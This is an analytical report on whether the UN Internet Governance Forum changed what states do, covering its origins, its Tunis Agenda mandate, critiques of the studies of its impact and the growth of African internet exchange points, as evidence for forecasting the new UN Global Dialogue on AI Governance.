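# What the Internet Governance Forum's Record Predicts for the UN Dialogue on AI

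## The Internet Governance Forum and the UN dialogue on AI: origins and powers

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a United Nations forum where governments, companies, civil society groups, engineers and academics discuss how the internet should be run. It has met every year since 2006, and its discussions are not binding. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a similar forum for artificial intelligence, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the AI Dialogue). It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and meets next in New York in May 2027. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), a group of 40 experts, reports to the AI Dialogue each year.

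The AI Dialogue has held only one session, so any forecast of what it can achieve has to draw on older forums. The IGF, which has met for two decades, is an obvious candidate because the UN convenes it, non-governmental participants take part, and it has no power to decide. What its record may tell us about the AI Dialogue depends first on whether the IGF changed what states and companies do and, if so, on whether the conditions behind that change also hold for AI. A narrower question is whether a forum of this kind could influence how developers of the most capable AI systems manage severe risks.

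A process is multilateral if governments alone decide, and multistakeholder if companies, civil society, academics and engineers participate beside them. The two terms stand for rival views of who may legitimately make policy. Epstein (2013), in *The Making of Institutions of Information Governance*, traced this rivalry to the internet's early years. States had traditionally governed telecommunications through treaties, but engineers and other non-state actors built the internet's governance outside that system and on a different idea of authority. A non-binding process creates no legal duty for participants, so a state or company can legally ignore its conclusions.

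Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Frontier risk management is what developers and regulators do to find, measure and limit severe risks from those models. It includes testing, safeguards, incident reporting and decisions not to release a model.

### The dispute over the naming system

The IGF came out of an argument about the domain name system, which translates names such as un.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root zone file, the master list of endings such as .org and .br, sits at the top of the system. In the early 2000s a private body in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), managed the system. The US Department of Commerce oversaw ICANN and authorised changes to the root zone file, and no other government had a comparable role.

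Other governments raised their objections at the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit that met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Leaders could not settle the matter in Geneva, so they asked the UN Secretary-General to appoint a group to study it. The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) had 40 members from governments, business and civil society, who served in a personal capacity and on an equal footing. Unilateral US control of the root zone was first on its list of priority issues. The group agreed that no single government should have a pre-eminent role in international internet governance, but it could not agree on what should replace the US role, so it proposed four models.

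| Model | Who would oversee the naming system | Place of companies and civil society |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A Global Internet Council of governments, anchored in the UN | Advisory |
| 2 | No new oversight body, perhaps a stronger governmental committee within ICANN | Full and equal participation in a discussion forum |
| 3 | An International Internet Council led by governments | Advisory |
| 4 | A committee appointed by a government-led Global Internet Policy Council | Observers in the council, equal participants in a separate forum |

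The members did agree to recommend one institution, a new space for dialogue among all stakeholders. They did so partly because developing countries had no general forum for internet policy, since bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) did not have global membership. The members designed all four models to sit alongside the new forum, so it was compatible with every position on oversight, including that nothing should change.

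The US government had already said that it would keep its "historic role" in authorising changes to the root zone file and continue to oversee ICANN. This commitment appeared in *U.S. Principles on the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System*, issued on 30 June 2005 by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. The statement also encouraged continued dialogue on internet governance in various forums. But in an account published by APC, an association of civil society groups, a participant recalled that the US, the private sector and the Internet Society, an organisation of the technical community, had opposed the idea of a new UN forum from the beginning. He credited civil society members of the working group with getting it adopted.

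In September 2005 the European Union proposed a "new cooperation model" built on public-private partnership. US officials read this as a step toward intergovernmental control. On 7 November Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Commerce Secretary Carlos Gutierrez wrote to the British Foreign Secretary, whose country held the EU presidency, to object to "burdensome intergovernmental oversight and control". Accounts differ on how much the letter mattered. JURIST's *Rice letter instrumental in keeping US control over internet* (2005) suggested that it may have been decisive. David Hendon, in *From Oversight to Enhanced Cooperation*, recalled that it had no effect on the negotiators and that no British minister or senior official ever mentioned it to him. As the EU's lead negotiator, Hendon is a good source on the negotiations, but a less reliable one on how far known US opposition had already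 shaped European opinion.

Negotiators met again outside Tunis on Sunday 13 November, three days before the summit opened. Some 500 people took part in the committee on internet governance. By Monday lunchtime the EU delegation could see no way forward. Hendon decided that agreement was possible only with wording that was not already associated with any country and that people could interpret differently. A colleague drafted half a page making three points: governments needed a way to influence matters of legitimate policy interest, the organisations running the internet should create it, and a multistakeholder forum would let companies and civil society debate the issues with governments and those organisations. For the first two points he coined the phrase "enhanced cooperation" because it had no history. The US delegation indicated that it could possibly accept the text, as did Brazil,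 which spoke informally for the countries on the other side. After a day of redrafting, no objections remained by late Tuesday evening.

According to DW's *US Retains Control of Internet Traffic System* (2005), the agreement preserved US control over ICANN, gave the new forum no concrete powers and set no target for the outcome of enhanced cooperation. The chief US negotiator, David Gross, noted with satisfaction that it had "created no new international organizations". The US kept its oversight role until 2016. A forum without powers was the compromise because a forum with authority over the naming system would have been the intergovernmental oversight that the US had refused, while no forum at all would have left the other governments with little more than the phrase "enhanced cooperation". The Internet Governance Project, a research group that favours governance by non-state actors, describes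 the text as a diplomatic compromise that hid the conflict between the two models without resolving it.

Some observers expected more from the forum than its powers implied. RFE/RL quoted one who conceded that it had no regulatory mechanism but predicted that regular discussion of problems among governments, business and civil society would lead to "some norm-setting activity". This prediction, an early version of the case for the IGF, can now be checked against two decades of meetings.

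### What the Tunis Agenda permits and rules out

Governments at the World Summit on the Information Society adopted the *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005). In paragraph 72, they asked the Secretary-General to convene the IGF and gave it twelve tasks.

Most of the IGF's tasks consist of discussion and exchange. It may discuss public policy issues related to internet governance, including "critical Internet resources", which include the naming system at the centre of the dispute. It may help bodies that handle different parts of internet policy talk to one another, take up issues that no existing body covers, and work with intergovernmental organisations on matters within their remit. Its tasks also include spreading information and best practices, drawing on academics and engineers, and publishing its proceedings.

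Several of the IGF's tasks concern developing countries. It may advise on ways to make internet access available and affordable there sooner, help build local expertise in internet governance, and strengthen those countries' engagement in other governance bodies. It is also meant to help find solutions to problems arising from the use and misuse of the internet, especially those that affect everyday users.

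Two provisions go a little further. One allows the IGF to continually assess how far internet governance processes embody the principles the summit adopted. The other allows it to look for new issues, alert the public and the responsible organisations to them, and, "where appropriate, make recommendations". The power to recommend is the strongest item in the mandate, but the Tunis Agenda sets no procedure for using it, including who would adopt a recommendation, by what majority, and who would judge whether one was appropriate.

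The mandate is also weaker than the one the Working Group on Internet Governance had proposed a few months earlier. The working group wanted the forum to be able to "make proposals for action" on issues that nobody else was dealing with, but under the Tunis Agenda its task is to discuss them. The Tunis Agenda also provides for recommendations on emerging issues only "where appropriate", a condition the working group had not included.

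Paragraph 77 sets the limits:

- The IGF has no oversight function.
- It does not replace existing arrangements, mechanisms, institutions or organisations, and is to involve them and use their expertise.
- It is a "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process".
- It has no involvement in the day-to-day or technical operation of the internet.

Because of these limits, the IGF can affect conduct only through others. If participants at a meeting conclude that ICANN should change a policy, or that a government should stop shutting down networks, ICANN or that government still decides whether to do so. The requirement not to duplicate other work also gives existing organisations grounds to object when the forum moves into their fields.

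The Tunis Agenda also left open the question of who should make policy. Paragraph 73 describes the forum as both "multilateral" and "multi-stakeholder". Paragraph 35 treats policy authority over international internet issues as the sovereign right of states and gives the private sector an important role in technical and economic matters. In the Internet Governance Project's view, this division of roles could never work because the technical and policy sides of the internet can't be separated in practice. Paragraphs 68 to 71 set up a separate process, enhanced cooperation, to enable governments to carry out their responsibilities "on an equal footing". Governments dissatisfied with the compromise could therefore keep pressing their case outside the IGF, through enhanced cooperation.

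### The parts of the IGF

Paragraph 73 called for a "lightweight and decentralized structure", and the IGF began with little more than a yearly meeting and a small secretariat. It has since grown into several loosely connected parts.

The forum's central meeting is held annually, usually in a different country each year, starting with Greece in 2006. Norway hosted in 2025, and the 2026 meeting takes place in Nairobi in December. Global Partners Digital's *Internet Governance* puts attendance in the thousands and notes that anyone can take part, in person or remotely.

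The Multistakeholder Advisory Group plans the meeting. ECNL (2025), a civil society organisation that works on non-profit law, describes it as 40 to 50 people whom the UN Secretary-General appoints to advise on the programme, the schedule and the work between meetings. The Internet Governance Forum's *The Multistakeholder Advisory Group, 2026* lists 40 members from 40 countries: 13 from governments and nine each from business, civil society and the technical community. Governments are the largest group but have less than a third of the seats. The group's influence lies in advising on which topics people will discuss, and it has no mandate to adopt positions on their behalf. A secretariat at the UN Office in Geneva supports it. The Secretary-General also established a Leadership Panel to raise the forum's profile and impact.

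Between annual meetings, smaller groups work on particular subjects. Dynamic coalitions are informal groups that bring together several kinds of stakeholder to work on a single issue. Digital Watch's *Internet Governance Forum in 2024* dates the idea to the first meeting, in Athens. Best practice forums collect experience on practical problems, which in 2014 included spam, online child protection and the teams that respond to computer security incidents. Policy networks do comparable work on broader questions, such as the fragmentation of the internet.

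The remaining part consists of national and regional IGFs, which local organisers run independently and voluntarily on the model of the global meeting. They exchange topics and findings with it. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document* of December 2025, which also made the IGF permanent, counts more than 170 of these initiatives, including youth forums, in a majority of UN member states. They matter when assessing the IGF's influence because national officials, regulators and network operators can act on a local discussion without waiting for an international agreement.

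### From the Global Digital Compact to the AI Dialogue

The AI Dialogue began as a commitment in the Global Digital Compact, a set of agreements on digital technology that the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. In paragraph 56, reproduced in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, governments decided to establish a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on AI governance. An advisory body to the Secretary-General had recommended the panel, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

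The Compact left the design of the AI Dialogue and the Scientific Panel open. The schedule in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists the start of consultations on 17 January 2025, a first draft on 19 March and a fifth reading of that draft by 12 May. On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. The resolution is the legal basis of both bodies and limits them to non-military uses of AI.

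The AI Dialogue's function is to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned, and facilitate open discussion of AI governance. Its stated aims are to help AI contribute to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides within and between countries. The resolution names seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity, including access to AI applications and high-performance computing in developing countries
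- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- the compatibility of different approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open AI models

The agenda does not name frontier AI. The first subject and the item on human oversight are both broad enough to include frontier risk management, but the agenda also covers development and access, and the session lasts at most two days a year.

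Unlike paragraph 77 of the Tunis Agenda, the resolution does not expressly bar the forum it creates, the AI Dialogue, from overseeing anyone or replacing existing bodies. In practice the Dialogue's limits are much the same, because the General Assembly gave it no authority beyond discussion. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) calls it the first universal forum on AI governance with a General Assembly mandate and notes that it does not displace the work of smaller groups such as the G7, the G20 and the OECD.

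Each session consists of a multistakeholder plenary with a high-level segment for governments, a presentation by the Scientific Panel and thematic discussions. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The Assembly scheduled two sessions. The first accompanied the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2026, and the second will accompany a UN forum on science and technology in New York. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the second session's dates as 3 and 4 May 2027 and its co-chairs as the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea.

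Unlike their predecessors, those co-chairs must hold consultations between governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, though other stakeholders can contribute. The AI Dialogue is therefore multistakeholder in discussion but closer to multilateral when there is a text to agree, and that text would also be non-binding.

The Scientific Panel supplies evidence for the AI Dialogue. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Each year they produce a summary report and present it at the Dialogue. The report is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can describe what research shows about AI's risks and benefits but not tell governments what to do. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the United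 States asked for a recorded vote, though it had let the founding resolution pass without one six months earlier. Newsday reported the result as 117 to 2, with the US and Paraguay against.

The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the Geneva session. At the release, Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two co-chairs, warned that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The panel can thus raise severe risks in the AI Dialogue, whose list of seven subjects does not guarantee that they will be discussed.

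Neither body has a secure future. The Secretary-General must support them from existing resources, and the resolution encourages governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue both during its review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, four months after the New York session. The IGF's founders allowed up to five years before its first review.

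## What counts as influence, and how the IGF's influence has been studied

A forum influences a decision if the decision would have been different, or would have come later, without it. Evaluators can't observe how the past two decades would have gone without the IGF, so they have to estimate this counterfactual by comparing similar cases or by reconstructing how a particular decision came about.

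The IGF makes no decisions, so it can only have influence through people and bodies that do. Suppose a telecoms regulator learns at an IGF workshop that her country's licence rules discourage operators from building an internet exchange point (IXP), a site where local networks swap traffic directly instead of paying to route it abroad. Back home, she persuades her agency to drop the rules, and operators open an exchange. If any of these steps is missing, the workshop did not lead to the exchange. Even if every step took place, the exchange might have opened without the workshop, for example if the agency had already drafted the change before she travelled.

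| Step | Usual term | Evidence for it | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone raises a topic | Output | Programmes, transcripts, attendance records | The topic was already in the news |
| Participants learn something or meet someone | Outcome | What they knew, and whom they worked with, before and after | They would have learned it elsewhere |
| A body with power decides | Outcome | Drafts, citations, minutes, testimony from drafters | Domestic politics, lobbying or funding |
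| Conduct changes | Impact | Measurements before and after, with a comparison group | Market growth or falling costs |

Outputs are the easiest of these to count. The IGF Secretariat's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026) records more than 9,000 participants and 260 sessions for the 2025 meeting. It covers the year under four "expected accomplishments": conditions for dialogue, collaboration between organisations, exchange of information, and the capacity of developing countries to take part in internet governance. The IGF could achieve all four without any government or company changing a policy.

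Comparing conduct before and after a discussion isn't enough to show influence either. The number of IXPs in Africa grew while IGF participants were discussing them, but internet use was growing too, and more users mean more local traffic to exchange. A researcher would also need some reason to think that, without the discussions, fewer exchanges would have opened or they would have opened later.

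### What participants report

Most research on the IGF's influence relies on asking its participants. In 2009, as the end of the first five-year mandate approached, the Secretariat invited participants to comment on the forum's impact. One reply came from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a Canadian research organisation. Creech, Maclean and colleagues (2009), in *Review of the Mandate of the Internet Governance Forum*, suggested that the IGF might add value by improving decisions in ICANN and in technical standards bodies. But they found it "difficult to tell" whether an IGF discussion had changed any particular decision in those bodies.

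The IISD team also looked at its own country, Canada. Government hearings and public forums there were then covering several of the IGF's subjects, including security, content and open access, and the team saw no sign that anyone referred to the equivalent IGF discussions. The test is informal but good, because it starts where officials make decisions and works back to the forum.

The IISD supported a second five-year term for the IGF and said that it could not have advanced its own agenda without such an arena. Its examples of progress included a civil society network that had added sustainable development to its goals and a training organisation that had offered to teach the subject. Most of the examples involved organisations already active in internet governance, and Creech and colleagues acknowledged that the IGF's effect was much less clear outside its "core community". Because the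 IISD supported the IGF, its doubts are more persuasive than its praise. Still, Creech and colleagues based this short consultation reply on their own experience, so their failure to find an effect is only weak evidence that there was none.

DiploFoundation, a non-profit that trains officials from developing countries in internet governance, carried out a larger study that autumn. *Internet Governance Forum*, by Paque, Milovanović and colleagues, draws on a survey of 239 people from 81 countries and interviews with 30 specialists. The researchers recruited survey respondents through internet governance mailing lists and Diplo's own website, Facebook page and online community. They estimated that the invitation reached between 1,000 and 2,000 people, so about one in eight to one in four replied.

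Respondents rated the IGF's impact on 14 subjects, such as privacy, internet access and child safety, from 1 (none) to 5 (very good), once for their own country and once for the world. The researchers defined impact as progress in discussion and the spread of knowledge, which puts it in the first two steps of the chain. Global ratings were higher than national ones for all 14 subjects, and every difference was statistically significant. The IGF may have done more for international discussion than for national debates, or respondents may have been stricter about their own countries because they knew them better.

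On a separate question about their local communities, about 10% of respondents reported visible and significant changes, 42% saw a visible but not very significant impact, and 30% thought the IGF had not reached their community. The rest did not answer.

Paque and colleagues described their sample as equal to about 18% of average attendance at the first three annual meetings. But only 45% of respondents had attended an IGF meeting, in person or remotely, and those respondents equal only about 8% of average attendance. The researchers thought a standard evaluation was impossible because the IGF had no measurable results to judge it by, so they called their work a mapping study. Many participants credited the IGF with contributing to a 2009 agreement that loosened US control over ICANN, but the researchers could not separate its contribution from that of domestic American politics.

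The most extensive of these studies, *Net Effects* (Caeiro, Zsiboracs and colleagues, 2024), came fifteen years later and set out to document what the IGF had achieved since 2015. The UK government commissioned the study, and researchers working for the DNS Research Federation, a British non-profit, carried it out. Between October 2023 and February 2024 they held 44 interviews with 48 people, 58% of them from the Global South. They conducted 29 of the interviews in person at the IGF's annual meeting in Kyoto.

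The interviewees had attended at least two IGF meetings, spent several years in internet governance leadership, or both. The team gave priority to people with leading roles in the IGF or the internet industry, and its list includes two members of the IGF Secretariat and staff from ICANN, the Internet Society, Microsoft and Google. The selection sensibly favored people who knew the forum's history, but interviewing them was a poor way to find out whether the forum mattered to anyone else.

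Interviewees rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On extending the IGF's mandate, 93% chose 4 or 5, and the average was 4.9, so nearly all of them must have chosen 5. A smaller share, 70%, chose 4 or 5 for the statement that they could think of "at least one example" of a useful or relevant policy impact in their region or stakeholder group, and the average was 4.3.

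Participants could agree fully on the basis of a single example, so the second result does not mean that 70% rated the IGF's policy impact as high. The suggested examples also included access to knowledge and training, so someone could agree because of a useful course that had changed no policy. Even so, three in ten of these very experienced participants did not agree.

The researchers also asked what interviewees would miss if the IGF ended, which comes closer to asking what difference the forum makes. Some expected developing countries and small organisations to lose a serious amount of influence. Others said they would have to spend more time and attend more specialised meetings to hear the same range of views. The IGF may mainly make information easier to get for people who can afford to travel, but without the forum, people who can't might not get the information at all. Both answers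 are predictions by people who wanted the forum to continue.

Creech and colleagues warned in 2009 that an assessment by insiders measures the satisfaction of people who have already decided that the forum is worth their time. Such an assessment cannot explain why others stay away, however many participants it includes. Participants were still being asked in June 2025, when the moderator of a plenary on the IGF's impact invited the audience to answer a live poll on what the forum had meant to them.

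### What word counts can show

Besides conducting 44 interviews, Caeiro and colleagues analyzed 1,548 documents containing about 12 million words. Most were workshop proposals (587) and transcripts (838), and the rest included reports from annual, national and regional meetings. The total includes the interviews, so the documents are not an entirely separate source of evidence.

The team used software to extract the 5,000 most common four-word phrases from each year's workshop transcripts, removed stock phrases and duplicates, and grouped the rest into about 30 themes. It then tracked how often the terms in each theme appeared relative to all the words spoken or written. Transcripts were available for nearly all workshops in most years, but for only roughly 60% in 2022 and 2023.

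The results show that the agenda responds quickly to events outside the IGF. Only two sessions mentioned disinformation in 2016, but the number rose sharply in 2017, after disinformation scandals in several elections. No sessions mentioned the pandemic before 2020, and mentions peaked in 2021. In the forum's annual reports, mentions of the transfer of the naming system out of US oversight peaked in 2014, the year the US government announced the transfer.

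This is useful evidence about outputs, and it counters the criticism that UN forums are slow to notice new problems. But it cannot show that the discussions had any effect. If anything, the order of events suggests that the outside world influenced the IGF.

AI is a possible exception. Discussion of AI at the IGF had an early peak in 2018, well before ChatGPT made it everyday news, and Caeiro and colleagues take this as a sign that the forum identifies issues early. To establish that, they would need the same counts for parliaments, newspapers and other international bodies, which may have been discussing AI just as much in 2018. Even if the IGF was clearly earlier, that would not show whether anyone acted differently as a result.

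### Case histories

Caeiro and colleagues used case studies to connect discussion with decisions. They classed a case as direct impact if they found strong evidence that the IGF had influenced a particular policy outcome, and as indirect impact if the IGF had contributed to an outcome that other forces probably shaped as well. They classed IXPs and community networks (networks that local people build and run themselves) as direct impact, and the naming-system transition and online harms as indirect.

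The direct group also includes the growth of national and regional IGFs and the training of young leaders. Both may be valuable, but neither in itself changes what a state or company does. The classification is generous because the team based its criteria on the tasks in paragraph 72 of the Tunis Agenda, most of which the IGF can fulfil by holding good discussions.

The quality of evidence varies considerably between cases. When Brazil's telecoms regulator recognised community networks in 2020, it cited a manual that an IGF dynamic coalition had produced, so the link between an IGF group and a body with power is documented. The study also says that India's 2016 ban on Free Basics, a Facebook service that gave free access to selected websites, "correlates with" IGF discussions, but the workshop it cites as an example took place in 2018, two years after the ban.

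The team also set out to document how the IGF had "generated a positive impact", and it asked interviewees for success stories. It did not collect a matching set of discussions that led nowhere, so readers can't tell whether the successes are typical of the hundreds of workshops held since 2016 or rare exceptions. In its recommendations, the team notes that other institutions too often fail to examine the IGF's outcomes properly, which suggests that the successes may be exceptions. If so, what participants learn often doesn't influence what bodies with power decide.

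ICANN and the Internet Society's *Footprints of 20 Years of the Internet Governance Forum* (2025) consists entirely of case histories on 12 subjects, from internet exchange points to disability access. Nearly all describe a problem, some related IGF activity, and later developments. The report does not explain how the authors chose the subjects or tested whether the activity caused the developments. The authors acknowledge in the introduction that the IGF's impact is "difficult to trace" because implementation happens elsewhere and in many places at once.

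The publishers' own work is an obvious alternative explanation for several cases. The Internet Society launched a scheme to make the routing of internet traffic more secure, and membership grew from nine network operators to more than 1,000 participants within a decade. IGF sessions discussed the scheme, but it also offered training, courses and tools for checking compliance. The Internet Society also gave more than $3.1 million to 85 community networks between 2020 and 2024. The money and training may have mattered far more than the sessions, and *Footprints* does not separate their effects.

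Readers can easily miss the difference between contributing to a change and causing it. *Footprints of 20 Years of the Internet Governance Forum*, a summary by InternetNZ, which runs New Zealand's .nz domain, says of the increase in African internet exchange points that "this growth came from sharing ideas at IGF sessions". The report it summarises makes a weaker claim, that conversations and relationships across the IGF network had contributed to the increase.

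The IGF Secretariat published its own review, *IGF Achievements and Impact (2005–2025)*, in September 2025. The Secretariat's announcement of the booklet lists three case studies, on the naming-system transition, IXPs and community networks. Caeiro and colleagues had examined all three cases the year before, and *Footprints* also includes them. The agreement among these publications does not amount to three independent findings, especially since organisations close to the IGF produced two of them and people close to it supplied much of the testimony for the third.

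### Funding and timing

All these assessments appeared when the IGF's future was under discussion. The IISD and DiploFoundation wrote theirs before the forum's first renewal, and the other three came out in the two years before the General Assembly made the forum permanent in December 2025. ICANN's press release for *Footprints*, *What Holds the Internet Together and Why It's Now at Risk* (2025), links the report to the General Assembly's review and calls for renewed attention to the existing model. The IGF Secretariat lists its reporting on 20 years of achievements among its activities in support of the review.

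The sponsors had an interest in the results. The Secretariat was describing its own work, and ICANN had the most to lose if the alternative to the IGF was intergovernmental control of the naming system. DiploFoundation's partners were the US telecoms company AT&T, the Commonwealth IGF and the communications ministry of Egypt, which was about to host the 2009 meeting. One interviewee who praised the forum was an AT&T executive whom the researchers also thanked for help with the project. These interests don't make the findings false, and the UK-funded study reported real weaknesses, including crowded agendas and poor records of discussions. But nobody with a reason to look for failure has had a comparable budget for studying the forum.

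The formal reviews did not fill the gap. *Under the UN's Shadow*, from the Indian think tank ORF, argues that the 2015 review should have evaluated how well the IGF enabled people to take part in shaping the internet. Discussion centred instead on whether to renew the IGF's mandate.

### Academic accounts

Scholars have had less at stake in the IGF's renewal. One World Trust's *How the IGF has worked so far* (2021) summarises the work of two. In a 2013 article, Epstein saw a growing number of cases where the IGF's influence could be traced, mostly in who takes part in policymaking. In 2010, for example, a UN working group began with only government members. After civil society groups objected, the UN invited non-governmental participants to contribute actively. Epstein argued that such participation could not have developed separately from the IGF.

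This claim depends on what would have happened without the IGF, and it is open to question. ICANN involved companies and engineers in decisions before the IGF existed, and the working group that proposed the IGF already had civil society members. Epstein's other example is the US refusal to sign a telecommunications treaty in 2012. American officials said they refused partly because the treaty was inconsistent with the multistakeholder model, but the US had opposed intergovernmental control just as firmly in 2005. The IGF may have given these positions a shared vocabulary and more supporters without creating them.

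In 2010, Milton Mueller described the IGF as a place where critics of existing arrangements could keep raising their objections without much harm to those who preferred the status quo. If he was right, the forum's main influence may have been to prevent change by absorbing pressure for it. A study that collects success stories would miss this influence, because the evidence would be decisions that governments never took.

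One World Trust itself concludes that it is difficult to name any concrete change and say with confidence that the IGF directly influenced it.

### What a stronger study would do

One better method is to start with a decision and trace it back through documents. A researcher would compare drafts from before and after an IGF meeting, look for borrowed wording, check which officials attended, and interview drafters who did not. A good first case is the Brazilian regulator's citation of the community networks manual. The citation shows that the manual reached the regulator, but not that the regulator would have decided differently without it. A Brazilian academic institution helped publish the manual, so it might have reached the regulator without the IGF. Earlier drafts and records of domestic lobbying could help settle whether the IGF made a difference.

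Another method is to compare countries with and without a national IGF. Researchers would measure an outcome, such as the number of IXPs, in both groups before and after the national IGFs began, and then calculate:

effect = change in countries with a national IGF − change in countries without one

Suppose the average number of exchanges per country rose from one to four in countries with a national IGF and from one to three in the others. The estimated effect of the forums would be three exchanges per country from a before-and-after count, but only one from comparing the two increases.

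The calculation assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is doubtful. National IGFs depend on volunteers, so they probably start where engineers and activists are already well organised, and those people might have built exchanges anyway. Comparing countries that started early with those that started later would reduce this problem but not remove it. The calculation could also understate the IGF's effect, because people from countries without a national IGF can attend regional and global meetings, and the comparison would miss any benefit that both groups share.

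None of the studies described here makes this comparison, and Caeiro and colleagues trace documents in only a few of their cases. They did gather some of the necessary data, including figures on the growth of national IGFs and a map of African IXPs. More data may become available, because the Internet Society's *WSIS 20 Implementation Non Paper* (2026) has a section on roadmaps and measurements that covers IXPs. With regular figures, researchers would have a baseline, but they would still need a comparison group to estimate how much of any change the IGF caused.

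## Did the IGF change what states do?

Supporters of the IGF most often credit it with three changes in what states do: the spread of internet exchange points in Africa, new licences for community networks, and the end of US oversight of the naming system. Each counts as influence only if evidence connects a discussion to a decision and leaves little room for other explanations. Governments also spent years at the IGF discussing who should have authority over the internet and whether states should shut it down, but those discussions produced much less change.

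### Internet exchange points in Africa

*Footprints of 20 Years of the Internet Governance Forum* reports that Kenya's internet exchange cut delays from 200–600 milliseconds to 2–10 and saved providers nearly $1.5 million a year by keeping local traffic off foreign routes. Operators usually build exchanges, but governments can obstruct them. An exchange needs at least three networks, so a country with a telecoms monopoly can't have one, and some governments have required a licence to run one.

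Caeiro and colleagues call the IGF a "key driver" of the growth in African exchanges. They count 19 in 2010, 46 in 2020 and 53 in 2023, and one of their interviewees remembered "barely 12" working in 2007. The 2010 figure is probably too low. The Internet Society's *African Peering and Interconnection Forum* (2011), the proceedings of an August 2010 meeting of network operators in Nairobi, lists 24 exchanges in 19 countries, so Caeiro and colleagues may have counted countries. If there were 24 exchanges in 2010, the number nearly doubled by 2020.

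According to Caeiro and colleagues, global IGF sessions first spread the idea. From 2012, regional IGFs in Africa discussed how to pay for exchanges, and national IGFs then brought competing operators together with regulators. Caeiro and colleagues say this led some governments to open their markets to competition and others to clarify whether an exchange needed a licence, but they do not name the laws or the countries. Their most specific example comes from outside Africa. Participants in a 2018 session said that discussions at Bosnia's national IGF had led to an exchange there.

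The dates do not fit this account well. Caeiro and colleagues name Luxembourg and an EU-Africa trust fund among the donors whose funding followed the regional discussions. Both paid for the African Internet Exchange System (AXIS), an African Union project. The donors approved about €5 million for it in August 2010, according to the *Mid-Term Evaluation AFR/820* (2017) published by LuxDev, Luxembourg's development agency. That was two years before the regional IGFs turned to funding. Earlier IGF sessions, such as one on internet exchanges in Rio de Janeiro in 2007, could have influenced the donors. But the African Union Commission's *The African Internet Exchange System (AXIS) Project* (2016) traces the project to a continental infrastructure programme and does not mention the IGF.

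The Internet Society's *Moving Toward an Interconnected Africa* (2021) gives the number of exchanges founded in each five-year period:

| Period | Exchanges founded in Africa | Under way at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 2 | No IGF |
| 2001–2005 | 8 | No IGF |
| 2006–2010 | 6 | First five IGF meetings |
| 2011–2015 | 18 | IGF, Internet Society programme, AXIS |
| 2016–2020 | 14 | IGF, Internet Society programme, AXIS |

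Operators founded fewer exchanges in the IGF's first five years than in the five years before it. The number tripled only after 2010. *Vers une Afrique interconnectée* (Kende 2021), the full study behind these figures, links the timing to an Internet Society support programme that began between 2008 and 2010, the 2010 operators' meeting in Nairobi, and AXIS. Kende's explanation leaves out the IGF, although the Internet Society, which published the study, is one of the forum's strongest supporters.

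Kende's list appears to leave out exchanges that had closed by 2020, which weakens the figures. The IGF's influence could also have taken several years to show. Discussions in 2007 might have prepared regulators and operators to use the money when it arrived, but so might the African technical community's own meetings, which had trained network engineers since 2000.

AXIS offered much more than discussion. By February 2016 it had held workshops in 28 countries, where participants typically agreed to set up an exchange and formed a committee to decide its name, location and constitution. Trainers certified 500 people, and the project donated equipment to countries that were ready. The Commission credited this support with exchanges in 13 countries. The Commission may also have claimed too much, since the operators' 2010 list already included exchanges in three of those countries (Côte d'Ivoire,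 Mauritius and Swaziland). AXIS cannot account for all the growth. Of the 18 exchanges that Kende dates to 2011–2015, eight were in countries on the Commission's list and four were in South Africa, which already had the continent's most developed market.

LuxDev's evaluators considered the World Bank's help in paying for equipment "key to the project". They also found that 18 countries had taken no steps toward an exchange although money was available, and recommended finding out why.

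Other changes were under way too. Three submarine cables reached Kenya in the year before the 2010 meeting. Cheaper international capacity reduces what operators save by exchanging traffic locally, but it also brings in more users and networks, so its overall effect is hard to judge. In May 2010 a regional body of East African communications regulators and operators adopted a proposal from Kenya's association of service providers to let operators connect at exchanges in neighbouring countries without a local licence. Supporters attribute this kind of rule change to the IGF, but this one came through the regional body.

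Growth in other regions is another reason for caution. *Shaping the Internet* (Böttger, di Lallo and colleagues, 2018) uses a voluntary industry database to show that the number of exchanges worldwide tripled between 2008 and 2016. Over the same years, the number on Kende's African list rose from 16 to 37, a factor of 2.3. The comparison is imperfect because the sources differ and every region was exposed to the IGF, but it gives no sign that the number of exchanges grew unusually fast in Africa.

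Some of the gains may not have lasted. By March 2016, the Commission had reported or scheduled exchanges in Madagascar, Mauritania, Seychelles and Swaziland, but Packet Clearing House's *Report on Internet Exchange Point Locations*, a directory updated in January 2026, lists none in those countries. It also lists none in Ethiopia, where AXIS held a workshop and the IGF held its 2022 meeting.

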